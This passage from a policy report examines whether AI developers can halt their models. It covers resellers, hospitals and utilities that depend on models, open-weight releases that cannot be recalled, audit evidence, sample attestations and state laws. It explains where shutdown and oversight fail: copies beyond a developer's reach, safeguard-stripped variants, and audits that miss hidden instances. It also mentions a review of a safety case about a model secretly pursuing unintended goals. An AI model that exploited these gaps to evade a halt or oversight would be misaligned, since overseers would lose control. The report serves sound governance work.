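Distilled models, which are trained on the withdrawn model's answers, also keep working because they run from their own weights. The developer might notice from its request log that an account was collecting answers in bulk, but it can't see what happened to those answers afterwards. Many developers' terms forbid customers to train competing models this way. A breach would give the developer grounds to sue, but no technical way to stop the other model.

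Resellers make it hard for a developer to tell who is affected. A clinic may buy a note-taking product from a software company, which gets the model from a reseller, which buys it from a cloud host. The developer may see only the host's total usage, and the clinic may not know which model it uses, or that it uses one. Defense supply chains have the same problem. Contractors supply the US government with products that contain Claude or that they made with its help "to various degrees", Judge Lin noted. To remove Claude from its supply chain, the Pentagon gave its contractors the same 180 days as its own staff and told officials to write the restriction into current and future contracts. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't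 Contractors*.

### Hospitals, utilities and other dependent services

The federal government's withdrawal from Claude shows that a large organization may not know how much it depends on a model. President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on Friday, February 27. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. The Department of Health and Human Services said it would disable its version, and on Monday it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would have been better to do that work before the order. The Pentagon, which was using Claude in military operations, got up to six months to phase it out.

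A sudden stop can hurt people even when staff know how to do the model's work by hand, because there may be too few of them to keep up. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort patients' messages by urgency, and 60 messages arrive each hour. When the model stops, two nurses take over, each reading 20 an hour. The backlog grows by 20 messages an hour and reaches 120 after six hours. If 5 percent of messages are urgent, about six urgent ones are then waiting unread, and a patient who writes at that point will wait three hours for a nurse to read the message.

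Utilities face a different danger if an agent stops halfway through a task. For example, a water company's agent might open one valve and lose access to its model before closing another. Until an operator noticed, the valves would stay in a combination that nobody planned. The company can reduce this risk with ordinary control software that returns the valves to a safe position whenever the agent stops responding. The model's developer cannot add that protection from outside and usually cannot tell whether it exists.

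A developer's own records contain a customer's name, its industry if it gave one, and the number and timing of its requests. These details are a poor guide to how much harm a halt would cause. Steady traffic at three in the morning could come from an emergency department or from a company generating product descriptions. Cutting off a small account may do more harm than cutting off a huge one. The developer may not have even these details for customers who buy through a reseller.

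The developer can find out more by requiring each business customer, by contract, to state whether anyone's safety depends on the model, how long the service can manage without it, whom to call at any hour, and when the customer last tried working without it. Resellers would have to put the same questions to their own customers. Although the answers would go out of date, and some customers would exaggerate their importance in the hope of being cut off last, the developer could use the answers to plan a wind-down, meaning a sequence for halting the model that includes warning users and moving their work elsewhere. For example, if 40 out of 10,000 customers reported a risk to safety, staff could phone all 40 before or during a stop, though they could not phone all 10,000.

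Warning customers before a halt keeps the model running longer. In an ordinary retirement, a few more weeks do little harm. But if the model is helping someone attack a power grid, giving a hospital an extra hour also gives the attacker an extra hour, unless the developer can cut off the other customers first. The developer should decide in advance how much delay it would allow in each kind of emergency, and tell the customers who depend on the model. A hospital that knows it may get ten minutes' notice can arrange for more nurses to be on call, though it probably doesn't know how many it would need if it has never tried a night without the model.

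## Why open-weight releases cannot be recalled

A hospital can protect itself against a sudden halt by running a model from weights it has downloaded. On July 27, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model in the world. Developers could download, modify and independently host the model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026). Moonshot cannot reach a hospital's own copy, which protects the hospital from a halt but also means Moonshot could not stop that copy if the model turned out to be dangerous.

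### How published weights spread

Moonshot AI could not have recalled Kimi K3 even the morning after releasing its weights, because others would already have had time to download them. The files total 1.56 terabytes (TechNews 科技新報, *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重*, 2026), which takes about three and a half hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. Seven hours before the release, 1,821 people had signed up for an alert on the download page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026), and half an hour before, nearly 3,700 developers were waiting (Li, *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3*, 2026). The cloud companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks could run the model on the first day, and Huawei and Alibaba had already adapted it to their own chips.

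By October 5, *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price comparison on ModelIndex.ai, listed offers from 20 companies besides Moonshot, including Amazon and DigitalOcean. Twelve of them charged less than Moonshot for input text. The number of independent operators could be lower, because one of the 20 is a marketplace that may pass requests to others, or much higher, because a company that runs the model only for its own staff would not appear on a price list. Some hosts had also converted the weights to a different number format, so a search for the original file's fingerprint would miss their copies. These hosts maintain their own instances. When Kimi K3 slowed down at Fireworks on November 3, the company investigated and announced a fix nine minutes later, according to Fireworks AI's *Service Degradation for Kimi K3 US* (2026).

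The best download figures are for Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that Alibaba published in August. In late October, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 7.52 million downloads for it, a count that normally covers only the past 30 days. This count does not measure how many copies exist. An automated test that downloads the model again every hour adds 720 downloads in 30 days and may leave no copy behind, while a company that downloads it once and installs it on 500 machines adds one. Copies that people share by disk or through another website are not counted.

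Many users get the weights from someone other than the developer. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, updated its V4.1 Flash model in mid-October. Eleven days later, its own page showed 117,000 downloads, while a compressed version from the research group ISTA-DASLab showed 1.38 million. The real gap is probably smaller, because Hugging Face counts each file of a model in this compressed format as a separate download, and large models come in several files. Compression also lets more people run the model. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running models locally, lists compressed versions in its guide *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. The smallest runs on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory, and a slightly larger one chooses the same next piece of text as the original 88 percent of the time.

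Derivatives multiply even faster than hosts. Alibaba's Qwen models had just over 150,000 derivatives in August, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌* (2026), and more than 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), an increase of well over a hundred a day. Most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights that American organizations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). An order to halt a Chinese model and all its derivatives would therefore also apply to models released by American organizations.

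### What the developer can still do

The developer can stop its own service and prove that it has done so, in the same way as for any other model. If Moonshot stopped its service, its customers could move to another host the same day.

A developer can take down a model's download page, which stops new downloads from that address. In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published a model called WizardLM-2 on Hugging Face and removed it about a day later because the team had forgotten to test whether it produced abusive text. By then other people had downloaded the weights. They uploaded copies to Hugging Face, as the license allowed, and companies with no connection to the team began selling access to the model. Microsoft does not appear to have pursued the copies, however, so we can't tell from this case how many would have survived a determined effort to remove them.

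In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a link for downloading the weights through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another. Meta sent takedown notices, and GitHub removed a popular program for downloading the weights, but they remained available through BitTorrent because no single company hosted them there. Within weeks, programmers were running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta had stronger grounds for demanding removal than most open-weight developers would have, because its license did not allow anyone to pass the model on.

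A developer can still reduce new downloads by asking a large repository to remove the model. 华尔街见闻 reported that by the summer of 2026, 1.5 percent of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99.2 percent of downloads. If Qwen's derivatives follow the same pattern, about 2,550 of the 170,000 account for nearly all of their downloads there, and a repository could remove that many in a day. But people who already had the files would keep them. Where the license allows copying, the developer would also have no copyright claim, so removal would depend on the repository's goodwill or rules.

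Ending a model's license would not stop everyone from using it. DeepSeek released its October model under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work and has no termination clause. DeepSeek could put stricter terms on its next model, but people who already had this one would argue that their permission continued. More than 80 percent of Chinese models with over 20 billion weights have fairly permissive licenses, according to 钛媒体. Some developers keep more rights. Meta's Llama licenses, for example, require a user who breaks the terms to delete the model. That gives Meta grounds to sue a user it can identify, but an anonymous criminal would ignore the requirement.

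Notifying known hosts is probably the most useful step for a very large model. Few people own enough hardware to run Kimi K3 at full size, so most need a host. If all 20 hosts agreed to stop, casual users would lose access within hours. If only 16 agreed, the other four would gain a lot of customers. The developer can make agreement more likely by collecting emergency contacts in advance and explaining the danger in enough detail for a host's engineers to check it. Notifying hosts would not affect a well-funded attacker with private hardware.

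### Who answers for copies that nobody can stop

*SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that California's vetoed SB 1047 would not have required developers to shut down other people's copies of published weights. Some advocates of open models had argued that such models could never comply with the bill and that it would destroy open source. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, answered that the bill actually favored open models by exempting them from a rule that closed models would have had to follow.

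Mowshowitz supported the bill but thought the exemption left a serious practical problem, because no one could shut down an open model if that became necessary. The exemption would have removed the shutdown duty for the copies that were hardest to recover. Under the bill, a developer could truthfully have certified that it was able to carry out a "full shutdown" while thousands of strangers ran the same weights.

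The exemption was still the right choice for a shutdown duty. A law that required developers to stop copies they cannot reach would in effect ban publishing weights, and legislators who want such a ban should argue for it openly. SB 1047 instead imposed duties before release. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and required their tests to consider that someone might modify the model to make it more dangerous. The original developer also remained responsible for derivatives unless someone spent more than $10 million on further training. The flaw was the term "full shutdown", which would have misled anyone who had not read the definition.

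The AI Kill Switch Act could cover a host with no tie to the developer, but few hosts of open models are likely to earn the required $500 million a year from one system.

Two recent government measures address the sale and export of models, but neither would stop a copy that someone has already downloaded. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe an order from the US Department of Homeland Security that restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian purchasing. It is unclear how the order applies to models that others have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on their output. China's commerce ministry has proposed that companies get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, but approval would be automatic for open-source technology.

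### The case for publishing, and for deciding first

Supporters of open weights see the inability to recall a model as a benefit. The day after the Kimi K3 release, 华尔街见闻's *刚刚Kimi K3开源！* quoted the founder of the American company OsmanticAI, who called the model a local version of Fable 5 and urged people to download it so that nobody could take their copy away. The US government had forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 less than seven weeks earlier. Customers who had done nothing wrong lost access that night, and those with products built on it had to find a replacement within hours. A company with its own copy of an open model would not have had that problem.

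According to Li, Moonshot releases open weights to make advanced AI cheaper to obtain, encourage innovation, and give users more control over their data. In July, Nvidia and other companies added in an open letter that countries can use open models without depending on a foreign supplier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of people whom a commercial service would be unlikely to help. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones with no signal. Mozilla argues that these people own their models and needed nobody's permission.

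The argument for caution concerns the most capable models, since a cassava model, for example, is unlikely ever to need recalling. It depends on the fact that a developer can still publish its model after waiting two months but cannot withdraw it after publishing. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If only a limited group had received the weights, he thinks authorities might be able to stop them spreading further, but verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult.

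A developer can therefore make the recall decision before release. It can list the discoveries that would make it want the model back, such as a practical ability to help with a biological weapon, and test for them, including in versions that testers have deliberately modified. It can also sell access before it releases the weights. Moonshot did this for about ten days with Kimi K3, when it could still have stopped every instance it ran. Ten days is short, but Mozilla estimates that open models tend to match closed ones about four months later, and a developer can use those months to study how people misuse closed models of similar ability. That record will understate the risk if the closed model's safeguards blocked the worst requests, because users can remove an open model's safeguards.

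A developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall the copies, even if a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model. Waiting may achieve little in that case, which weakens the argument for any one developer to hold back.

### Can a lock travel with the weights?

If published weights ran only on approved chips, whoever approved the chips could stop the model. The chip-locked designs proposed for protecting stored weights would impose this restriction, but they don't yet exist as products. They also conflict with the purpose of an open release. Kimi K3 ran on chips from several competing manufacturers on its first day, and its users value it because nobody can switch it off.

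Another proposal is to publish a model that resists further training, so that people can use it but cannot retrain it for dangerous work. Barnett and colleagues gave this idea their lowest readiness grade in 2025. In one approach, developers simulate an attacker's training while they build the model, and adjust the weights until the attack makes little progress. But Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that such defenses could fail after modest changes to the attacker's method.

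Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better than earlier defenses. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out texts related to biological threats before training. The resulting models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, far more than those defenses had. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt, and an attacker with more time and data might get further.

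Ordinary open models have much weaker protection. DeepSeek released a model in mid-October, and by late October Hugging Face listed a version with 27,100 downloads in which somebody had removed the tendency to refuse requests. This shows how quickly people try to make such changes, though it isn't evidence against the newer defenses, because DeepSeek's model was not designed to resist them.

Even a perfect defense against retraining would not let the developer halt the model. Every copy would keep running, and the developer would have no remedy if it discovered a danger it had not thought to train against. By contrast, Barnett and colleagues gave their top readiness grade to limiting the release of dangerous models, because not publishing them requires no new technology.

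### What a developer can truthfully sign

Suppose the fictional developer of version 3.1 also published a smaller model, 3.1 Small, in September. An honest attestation might read:

"We published the weights of 3.1 Small on September 1, 2026, under the MIT license. We attach the fingerprints of the original files. At 09:00 UTC on December 1, we were running 40 instances, all behind our own API, and we can stop them within 30 minutes. We know of 14 other companies that sell access to the model. We have emergency contacts for 11 of them, and none is obliged to stop at our request. On the same day, we searched two public repositories and found 2,300 models listed as derived from ours. We do not know how many copies exist outside our systems, who has them or how many are running, and we cannot stop them. Our download figures are not an estimate of the number of copies. If we withdraw the model,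 people can keep using it indefinitely."

An auditor can check the dates, the fingerprints and the 40 instances, repeat the repository search, and call the 11 contacts. The auditor should also ask whether 3.1 Small is a derivative of version 3.1. If it is, the developer cannot claim it can halt version 3.1 and everything derived from it, however well it controls the larger model.

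## Putting the evidence together and judging it

The fictional developer of version 3.1 now has an inventory, agreements with three hosts, a custody record, the results of a rehearsal and a list of the copies it cannot reach. It needs to arrange these into one argument that links every claim to its evidence. If a regulator received them as separate folders, it could not quickly tell whether they described the same model.

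In engineering, a safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives this definition and dates the British nuclear industry's formal adoption of the method to 1965. A case about halting is narrower, because it only has to establish that named people can stop named copies within a stated time.

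The claim that a developer could halt all copies of its model divides into four smaller ones: the inventory lists every deployment in scope, somebody has agreed to stop each one, that person can do it within the time limit, and nothing restarts the model afterwards. Each needs both documentary evidence and an explanation of why that evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues criticize one AI safety case for leaving out such explanations. In the halting file, for example, a host's letter is good evidence of when its instances stopped if the host took the times from its own serving software. Writing that reason down makes a gap easier to see, since the letter would not cover instances that the host's researchers had started by hand.

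An inspector can test the file by picking an inventory entry at random and following it through the other records. Suppose entry 87 is a host's deployment in Dublin. The custody record should list a delivery to that host with the same fingerprint, and the contract should cover Dublin. After a rehearsal, the host's report should give the time of the model's last answer there, and customers' logs should show no later one. If the host reports a different fingerprint, the developer has to find out whether the host converted the weights to another format or is running weights that the developer never sent.

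### What it would take for evidence to mislead

The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Signed statement | The signatory is mistaken or lying |
| Internal documents | Nobody updated them after the systems changed, or staff ignore them |
| Machine logs | The logs omit some machines, or an administrator has altered them |
| A host's confirmation | The host makes a mistake, or has its own reason to hide a failure |
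| A test that outsiders watch | Staff prepared for it, or the developer chose an easy case |
| An inspector's own test | The inspector looks in the wrong places, or the developer recognizes the inspector's accounts |

Most of this order follows from *AS 1105*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on evidence for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. Asking staff whether a control works is never enough by itself. Auditors also cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind, so signed statements from ten managers would not replace one test.

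Evidence also has to be relevant. An inspector's test of the public API cannot reach research instances, so the developer's own instance log is more useful for those, even though it ranks lower. Before relying on the log, the auditor should check that it covers every machine and find out who could edit it.

The PCAOB also warns that observing a procedure provides evidence only about that moment, and that people may behave differently when watched. A surprise test reduces the effect of being watched, but only repeated tests provide evidence about other moments.

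A host's confirmation is much stronger evidence if it never passes through the developer. PCAOB's *AS 2310* sets out how auditors confirm facts such as a bank balance with an outside party. The auditor writes to that party and receives the answer directly. The auditor treats an answer given only by phone as no answer. When the auditor asks the party to write back only if it disagrees, silence is much weaker evidence than a reply.

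The auditor can also leave blanks for the other party to fill in. For example, the auditor would ask a host how many instances it was running in each region at 03:00 and at 04:00, and from which file, instead of asking it to confirm that it unloaded 14 instances in Frankfurt by 03:40. A busy employee can't answer the open question by ticking a box. Fewer hosts may reply because the form takes more work, and the auditor would then need another source, such as a direct view of the host's instance counts.

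### What an auditor can check today

| Part of the claim | Strongest evidence available now | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory is complete | Two separately compiled lists, chip-hour totals, and test deployments that the inventory staff don't know about | An auditor with access to invoices and serving software |
| The developer's own instances stop in time | A surprise rehearsal, with instance counts read on site | An independent auditor |
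| Hosts' instances stop in time | The same rehearsal, with each host's figures sent straight to the auditor | The auditor and the host; customers can check when answers stopped |
| Customers' and evaluators' instances stop | A test that they run in front of the auditor | The auditor, if they agree |
| Copies on government networks stop | A test by the government's own staff | An inspector with security clearance |
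| Nobody reloads the stored weights | Key-module logs compared with the instances started, plus staff interviews | An auditor, but only for copies that need the key |
| Somebody can act at any hour | An unannounced order to the duty officer at night | A regulator or auditor whom the developer has authorized |

The less an auditor trusts the company, the more the auditor has to investigate. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the first level, the auditor spends a few weeks working mainly through the API and largely accepts the company's formal statements. The paper estimates, with great uncertainty, that this costs $300,000 to $600,000. An auditor at this level could confirm that the public service refuses requests, but would have to rely on the company's word that the instances behind it had stopped.

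A second-level audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor sees records of how the company allocates its computing power and interviews staff in several departments. The auditor can therefore discover that engineers do not follow the written stop procedure, or that nobody has the password it mentions. The auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone and that the areas examined are typical of the rest, so an undisclosed system could escape notice.

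Only the fourth level is meant to detect small hidden inference jobs, using hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues said this level was not feasible at the time but might be ready in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. A regulator can therefore get good evidence now that an honest developer can stop the instances it knows about, but will mostly have to wait for the fourth level to catch a developer that is hiding one, unless an employee reports it.

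### The 200 deployments in one attestation

Suppose the 200 known deployments in the inventory example were all of version 3.1. The developer can itself stop the 120 behind its app and API and the 6 inside the company, for a total of 126.

An honest attestation might read:

> "This statement covers version 3.1, including copies converted to other number formats. At 12:00 UTC on November 2, 2026, our inventory listed 200 deployments. We can stop 126 of them ourselves. Within 45 minutes of an order from the chief security officer or the duty officer, our on-call team will unload every instance and turn off the software that replaces them. We depend on others to stop 72. Our three hosts run 60 of these and have agreed to unload every instance within 60 minutes of our call. In our rehearsal on October 11, two did so and the third took 125 minutes. We rehearsed with version 2.4, which has far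 fewer users. Customers run 8 deployments and outside evaluators run 4. They have agreed to stop within 24 hours, but nobody has tested this. We cannot stop the 2 deployments on government networks. We estimate that there are about four more deployments we have not found, and there may be more. This statement does not cover stored files, stolen copies, actions that agents have already started, or models derived from version 3.1. It expires on February 2, 2027, or earlier if we add a host or change our serving software. Signed on November 5, 2026, by the chief security officer."

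Suppose the two punctual hosts run 48 of the 60 host deployments. A reviewer who had checked the rehearsal records could provisionally accept the claim for those 48 and the developer's own 126, or 174 in total. The third host, with 12 deployments, needs another test. The developer has only promises for the 12 deployments with customers and evaluators. The reviewer should also ask the developer to justify the 45 minutes. Unloading version 2.4 from its own API took 29 minutes, and the developer has no measurements to show that 16 more are enough for a much bigger job.

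A score of 87 percent would be a misleading summary of 174 out of 200, because the true total is uncertain and one deployment can serve more people than fifty others.

The developer's press office might prefer the shorter version below.

| Overbroad statement | Fault |
|---|---|
| "We can shut down all copies of our model." | It names no version. "All" is false because of the 2 government deployments, and nobody can know about stolen copies. |
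| "We can do this immediately." | The clock has no start or end, and the slowest host took 125 minutes. |
| "Our partners have confirmed their full cooperation." | It doesn't say which partners, what they will do or how quickly. |
| "We regularly test our shutdown procedures." | It gives no date, model or result. A discussion around a table would count. |
| "Independent experts have reviewed these safeguards." | A reader can't tell who they were, what they could see or what they concluded. |
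| "The Trust and Safety Team" | No individual is responsible, and the statement has no date or expiry. |

A company's lawyers may dislike the longer version because it discloses several weaknesses. But disclosing a fault could help the company if the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, became law. When setting a penalty, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider whether the company had voluntarily disclosed the violation.

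### What a reviewer should ask

Reviewers can find serious faults by asking basic questions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind had published. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, but it had not defined "severe harm". The reviewers also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, or whether "AI model" included the tools and memory attached to it.

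A reviewer of a halting file might ask:

- What do "the model" and "internal" include?
- How old is the inventory, and what has the developer added since?
- Who chose the model, the hour and the places for each test, and who knew beforehand?
- Did every host answer the auditor directly, for every region?
- Where are the records of tests that failed or ended early?
- Which deployments has nobody tested?
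- Is the time limit short enough to prevent the harm?
- What event would make this statement untrue tomorrow?

The time limit is easy to overlook because a developer can meet it and still be too slow. The DeepMind reviewers cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty software on August 1, 2012. Within 45 minutes the software had sent more than four million orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million. A company that needed an hour to stop a similar failure would have been too late to prevent the damage.

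The same reviewers recommend that outsiders work out independently how harm could occur, then compare their findings with the developer's analysis. Before reading that analysis, a reviewer could list the ways a copy might survive a halt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) similarly recommends having people from outside the company look for "defeaters", meaning facts that would undermine a step in the argument. For example, a defeater for the claim that somebody can act at any hour would be that the only engineer who knows the stop procedure is on leave.

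Scoring the evidence numerically would probably add little. Two of the DeepMind reviewers tried formally estimating how much more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They found that the exercise helped their thinking, but the resulting figures were not directly useful.

A file that lists no exclusions is a bad sign, because every developer should at least exclude stolen copies. A six-month-old inventory is nearly as bad if the developer has added hosts since. If staff knew the time of every test, the results show only how fast they can work when they are ready. If a host did not sign, the reviewer should count its deployments as untested, whatever the developer writes about the relationship. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. In the example, a developer that kept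 the auditor out of its research systems would lose credit for the 6 deployments there.

### Could Illinois's audits cover stopping?

From January 1, 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. California and New York have no such requirement, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws and bills by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A Michigan bill would impose one but is not close to passing.

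The Illinois Act does not mention shutdown. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained the full-shutdown duty proposed in California's SB 1047. An Illinois auditor could still examine whether a developer can stop its model, because the Act requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the auditor must assess whether they follow it. The framework must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents and cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

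The audit's result would depend on what the developer chose to promise in its framework. If the framework promised two surprise rehearsals a year and a 60-minute limit at every host, the auditor would have to check whether the developer had kept those promises and report any material failure. The auditor would also have a right to the materials reasonably necessary for that check, which should include the inventory and the rehearsal records. If the framework promised only to "take appropriate action, which may include restricting access", the developer could pass the audit every year without stopping any copies of its model.

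An auditor could do a little more under another clause, which requires a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry them out. The auditor could reasonably ask who can order a stop outside working hours, but probably could not insist on a test.

The Illinois audits could therefore cover a developer's ability to stop its model, but the law does not ensure that they will. A simple amendment could add this ability to the subjects that every framework must address. Until then, investors, large customers or insurers could ask developers to include it voluntarily. A developer that did so could then be liable, as under California's SB 53, for false statements about whether it kept that promise.

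### Objections to putting it all in one file

A complete file would be even more useful to a thief or a saboteur than the inventory alone. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists information security risks, cost and damage to a company's reputation among the main drawbacks of outside reviews.

The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the file on its own premises. Illinois allows companies to require on-site review and to restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a small team examines a rival's secrets in a closed data room and stays out of business decisions those secrets could influence. The developer can also give the regulator an encrypted copy of the file and keep the key. If an incident occurs, the regulator can demand the key and see what the developer had recorded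 beforehand.

An auditor can check a halt without seeing the most dangerous information. The auditor needs to see fingerprints, instance counts and times, but does not need a copy of the weights. The developer can compute a fingerprint while the auditor watches, and the auditor can confirm that a host checks a caller's identity without learning the password. An auditor could still be careless or corrupt, but withholding the records would weaken the audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that some restrictions on access leave auditors able to judge only what a policy intends, not whether it works.

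People might also trust the file too much. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases risk this because they concentrate on testing a finished system just before release. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, rather than because of successful test flights. By the same reasoning, a developer should include evidence of how it built its systems to be stoppable, such as software that blocks unregistered weights from loading, because a rehearsal could succeed partly through luck.

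The file also has to be updated when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The sample attestation includes an expiry clause that does this, and it lists its own gaps, which makes it harder to mistake for a guarantee. A newspaper could still report that the company had "passed". A regulator could help by not issuing a pass at all and instead publishing a dated summary that lists the exclusions first.

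The last objection is that outsiders lack both the access and the skill to judge such a file. The lack of access is the more serious problem. The outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's argument had little contact with the company and could not see its internal safety analyses. They could find undefined terms and unsupported steps in the argument but could not check what happened inside Google. A regulator that receives only a published attestation will be in the same position.

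The lack of skilled auditors is less of an obstacle for halting than for most questions about AI. Judging whether a model would deceive its developers takes expertise that few people have. An auditor checking that a developer can halt its model mainly has to compare lists, read instance counts and time a test, which people who already audit cloud services could learn to do. They would need an AI specialist's help for some tasks, such as recognizing a derivative of the model or understanding how a training run saves checkpoints. Illinois accepts auditors who employ or contract with such specialists.
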